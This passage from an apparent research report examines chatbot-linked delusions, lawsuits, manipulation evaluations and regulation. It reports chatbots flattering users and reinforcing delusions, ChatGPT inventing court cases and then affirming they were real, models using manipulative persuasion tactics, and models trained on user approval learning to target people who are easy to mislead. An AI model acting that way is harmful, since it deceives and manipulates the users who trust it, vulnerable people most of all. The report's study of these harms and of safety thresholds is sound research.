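Some press accounts describe people with no such history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discuss a 29-year-old mother of two, reportedly with no earlier psychiatric illness, who began by asking ChatGPT for marriage advice. She later asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, and it replied that "guardians" were responding. She came to believe that one of them was her true partner. Pierre and colleagues urge caution about press claims of no prior illness, because without a careful clinical history a reporter can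 easily miss a mild mood disorder, heavy cannabis use or a family history of psychosis.

### What hospital records add

Hospital records can include cases that newspapers never reported. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words related to AI. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They classified each case by which of four roles the chatbot might have played.

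| Chatbot's role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | The patient's delusions were about the AI | 6 |
| Catalyst | It set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author | It developed a harmful story with the patient over many turns | 0 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless uses, such as searching for recipes. The groups' psychiatric histories were otherwise similar. Twenty-four of the 28 had already had outpatient psychiatric treatment, so a first episode of psychosis was rarely a patient's first contact with psychiatry. People in a first episode may be easier to mislead because they haven't yet learned to recognise their symptoms, or their doctors may ask more questions.

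Bergson and colleagues relied on clinicians' notes, not chat logs, so their count misses patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots and people who never sought treatment. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had come at a steady rate over the period. GPT-4o was known for agreeing too readily with users, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing.

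Coincidence alone would produce many such stories. If 20 in 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use chatbots, that would include 240,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and many of them would tell the chatbot about their delusions. To find out whether chatbots add to this number, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

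Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, collected 35 reported cases in which symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, drew on media accounts and court documents, and call AI-induced psychosis a working construct, not a validated diagnosis. Both are narrative reviews, which don't systematically find and grade every relevant case. Their samples also depend on which stories reporters, lawyers and doctors chose to publish. The same well-known stories can appear in several reviews, so agreement between reviews is weaker support than it looks.

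### Who influences whom

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages.

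In about half of the logs, users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as schemes for faster-than-light travel. A gap in knowledge plausibly mattered, because the users couldn't check the physics and the chatbot could discuss it fluently enough to make its approval sound informed. A physicist would have been harder to flatter, although Ms. A's case suggests that expertise doesn't always protect people.

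A user who is becoming ill might bring delusions to a chatbot that merely repeats them, or the chatbot might draw the user further into delusion. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the same 19 people's logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message from the user or the chatbot makes later delusional messages from either of them more likely, and this effect fades with every turn.

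The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's effect on the user. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but its effect lasted almost twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. It endorsed delusions in 28.6% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

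As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, predicting a message from earlier ones doesn't prove that they caused it. A week without sleep could make a user's messages steadily stranger, and the chatbot's replies might predict the change only because they responded to its first signs. The measurements are also rough, because a language model identified the delusional messages and human raters disagreed with about a third of the user messages it flagged. All 19 people were included because they had had delusions, and many came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the logs can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

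### What lawsuits allege

Lawsuits provide detailed accounts, but a complaint contains one side's unproven claims. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed alongside a related state lawsuit, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are, the gap between Soelberg and ChatGPT was mainly due to his illness and his trust in the chatbot.

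Several families have sued over the deaths of children. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025, accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product that helped him harm himself. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death. It claims that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began when he was 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The logs OpenAI gave the court are sealed, so the public sees only the parts each side chose to describe.

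The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026 after he died by suicide that April. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he was an outstanding student with no history of mental illness. He became interested in Stoic philosophy and began by asking ChatGPT whether it was a cult. The family alleges that over three months the chatbot led him towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death.

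If this account is accurate, the gap was in age, knowledge and trust. A 15-year-old new to philosophy was discussing it with a system that could produce an argument for almost any position. He had tried to protect himself by asking whether the subject was safe, but he asked the same chatbot.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Focal News reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the Habib case is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026 over a range of alleged offences. Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The eight complaints therefore can't count as independent investigations.

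### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Skilled professionals have also accepted false answers in their own field. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It made up several court decisions, which he cited in a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking them. When Schwartz had doubts about one case, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

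Schwartz surely knew more about legal practice than the ChatGPT of 2023, and a search of a legal database would have exposed the invented cases in minutes. But he didn't know that a chatbot could make up a source, so he greatly underestimated the chance of an error. His colleague LoDuca trusted him in turn. Pierre and colleagues describe bogus citations as a well-known fault of chatbots, and cite experiments in which users overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

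Invented court cases come to light because the opposing side has a reason to look them up. A real case with a slightly wrong summary is harder to catch, so the known examples probably leave out many less obvious errors. People who see through a chatbot rarely appear in case reports. One exception is the maintainer of an open-source project (someone who decides which changes go into shared software) who resisted an AI agent's pressure in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute.

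## How company thresholds and laws decide who needs protection

Developers and lawmakers have written both claims into rules. Several companies set a level of manipulative ability that calls for extra safeguards, whoever the user is. Some laws instead protect children, disabled people and others whom legislators consider easier to mislead.

### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Without extra safeguards, a model at such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would probably add to harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world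 without generative AI.

The definition doesn't mention who the user is, so it sets an absolute level, but it doesn't require superhuman ability. A model no more convincing than an ordinary con artist could in principle reach that level, because it can talk to millions of people at once. Google's rule is therefore a threshold for harm to society, and it is looser than the strict threshold claim.

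The level is also limited to misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate others. In most of the case reports, nobody was trying to mislead the user, and the chatbot simply agreed with her. Google leaves such harms to its general safety practices.

Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is new. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model, because manipulation does its harm more slowly than some other kinds of misuse and society can defend itself. This adaptation argument works fairly well for theft, since a slow campaign leaves time to respond. It works less well for the people the campaign reaches first, or for those who never learn they were misled.

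Reaching the level wouldn't automatically stop a release. Google would develop and test safeguards, then write a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also consider rival models, and if a public one is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning makes more sense for a propagandist, who can choose any available model, than for a user who would be misled by the one chatbot she asks on her phone.

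In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that might escape human control, but not manipulation. Google says it may add other levels. A lower tier for manipulation would suit a model that seriously misleads a small share of its users.

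### How Google tested its models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first assessment against the level. Google recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. Of these, 421 chatted with an AI that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with arguments for or against a position. Google compared how much the two groups' opinions changed and how willing they were to sign a petition or donate.

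The AI beat the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often, even when its instructions were only to help a simulated user decide. Google decided that the model had not reached the level, or come near the "alert threshold" set slightly below it, and released the model. Google based this decision mainly on the changes in people's opinions and behaviour, because the level concerns what a misuser could achieve.

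Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. For example, if 30 of every 100 flashcard readers changed their minds (odds of 30 to 70), that ratio would mean about 61 of every 100 people who chatted with the AI changed theirs. Google doesn't state in the text of either document what ratio would set off the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the models are to it.

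Some later, smaller models did not get their own test, and Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refer back to the assessments of larger models. That is reasonable if a weaker model is always less dangerous, but it may not be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that how a company finishes training a model affects persuasion more than the model's size does, and a small model may also make more mistakes.

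Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives manipulation more space, covering threat scenarios, the assessment itself and testing by outsiders. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Google's summary. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, but the summary doesn't list manipulation. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation, as one would expect if Google considered the model well below the threshold for manipulation.

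### What a test on average adults can miss

An average can stay the same while a model becomes much more dangerous to a few people. In Anthropic's records, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. If people in Google's test were vulnerable at the same rate, the 421 who chatted with the AI would include one or two severely vulnerable people, with about a one in four chance of including none. If a new model misled all of them, the overall result would move by less than half a percentage point, which is well within the margin of error of nearly five points.

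The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted conversations, not people. But people in the middle of a breakdown probably sign up for paid surveys less often than others, so the true number may be even smaller. Researchers also can't deliberately recruit them, for the ethical reasons that led Sabour and colleagues to exclude people with health conditions.

Google's test is still reasonable for its purpose. Someone who wants to swing an election needs to move a lot of ordinary people, and the average is the right measure of that. But a model that did not reach the level is not necessarily safe for everyone, and Google does not claim that it is.

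Google's level depends mainly on results, so a model can become more willing to manipulate without getting measurably closer to it, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it used more tactics than its predecessor. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measures how often models try to persuade people on extreme topics. In August 2025, several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did so on nearly all controversial and conspiratorial topics, though less often on plainly harmful ones. Newer GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini has got worse, though that change alone wouldn't bring Gemini to Google's level.

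Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue for counting attempts at manipulation as well as results, because an attempt disrespects a person's judgement even if it fails, and because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release more reliably than its effects. They also hoped that frequent attempts might predict success, but their results gave little support for this.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

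OpenAI once had its own threshold for persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical on four risks, including persuasion. A model would be rated critical on persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to what this report calls super-persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium in 2024 because of persuasion.

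In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address the risk through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual changes in opinion don't fit this description well. Google made a similar observation about speed, but it kept the threshold and used the observation to justify lighter security.

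There is a fair case for OpenAI's choice. A framework for catastrophes may be the wrong tool if chatbots typically cause everyday harms, and rules on how the model behaves apply to every conversation, however capable the model is. But such rules don't oblige the company to hold back a release. Ten days after the change, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. Users found the problem before the company did, and it began to withdraw the update three days later.

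Other developers still list manipulation as a risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

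### The European Code and Article 5

The European Union uses both approaches. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supports the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed, so it still has to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

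The Code describes the danger as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers the public and the oracle's guard. If a chatbot encourages one user's delusion, that user belongs to neither group, unless there are enough users like this to count as a large population.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. It also protects particular groups by banning systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million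 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second ban comes closest to the relative claim, because the same chatbot sales pitch could be lawful with one person and unlawful with another. The ban doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so a crude chatbot that talks a confused pensioner out of her savings could break it. It also doesn't always require intent, since the distortion can be the system's objective or its effect.

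The law's requirement of significant harm excludes ordinary advertising, but it also excludes small losses. The $5 losses from slanted insurance advice in the earlier example probably wouldn't qualify, however many people suffered them. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold partly because minor harm to many people can add up to large harm to society.

### Children and companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. For these users,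 they must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires similar reminders for users of any age.

The "reasonable person" in the California law is an average adult, even though the law exists largely to protect people who aren't average adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, who had declined mentally after a stroke, believed that a chatbot was a woman in New York. A reasonable person might have realized it was a chatbot, so the duty to disclose might not have applied.

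Reminders also address only one mistake, which is believing that the chatbot is human. Ms. A, the medical professional who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, knew that ChatGPT was a machine, and Blake Lemoine at Google knew he was talking to a machine too. Another reminder would probably have changed little for either of them.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so that likely minors get a more restricted version. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025.

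Age estimation makes errors in both directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of users are minors, and that a system recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, and miss 5 minors. More than half the people in the restricted version could therefore be adults, even if the system were fairly accurate. An adult can usually leave by proving her age, but the missed minors have no reason to report the mistake.

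Age is a rough measure of the gap. A 17-year-old who programs well may be harder to mislead about software than her parents are, and her judgement doesn't change on her eighteenth birthday. Lawmakers use age because it can be checked, and because children are on average easier to mislead and less able to recover from the harm.

### People outside the listed groups

| Rule | Who it is mainly for | Who can fall outside it |
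|---|---|---|
| Google's critical level | Society, against deliberate misuse on a large scale | A small minority whom the model misleads without anyone intending it |
| EU Code of Practice | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Individuals harmed one at a time |
| Article 5, ban on exploiting vulnerability | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | An able person outside her own field |
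| California's SB 243 | Users who mistake a chatbot for a person, people with suicidal thoughts, and known minors | An adult who knows it is a machine and trusts it anyway |

The cardiologist who asks about tax isn't young, disabled or poor, so a rule for listed groups doesn't protect her. She could still rely on Article 5's general ban if the answerer used deceptive techniques and cost her a lot of money. If the answerer was merely wrong and sounded certain, the ban probably wouldn't apply. A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because almost everyone is a novice in most subjects.

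An answerer could instead respond to signs in the conversation, such as a question the user plainly can't check, or talk of not having slept for days. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations does this for mental illness. But an operator that can recognise who is easy to mislead can also target those people. The models trained on simulated users' approval learned to do this.
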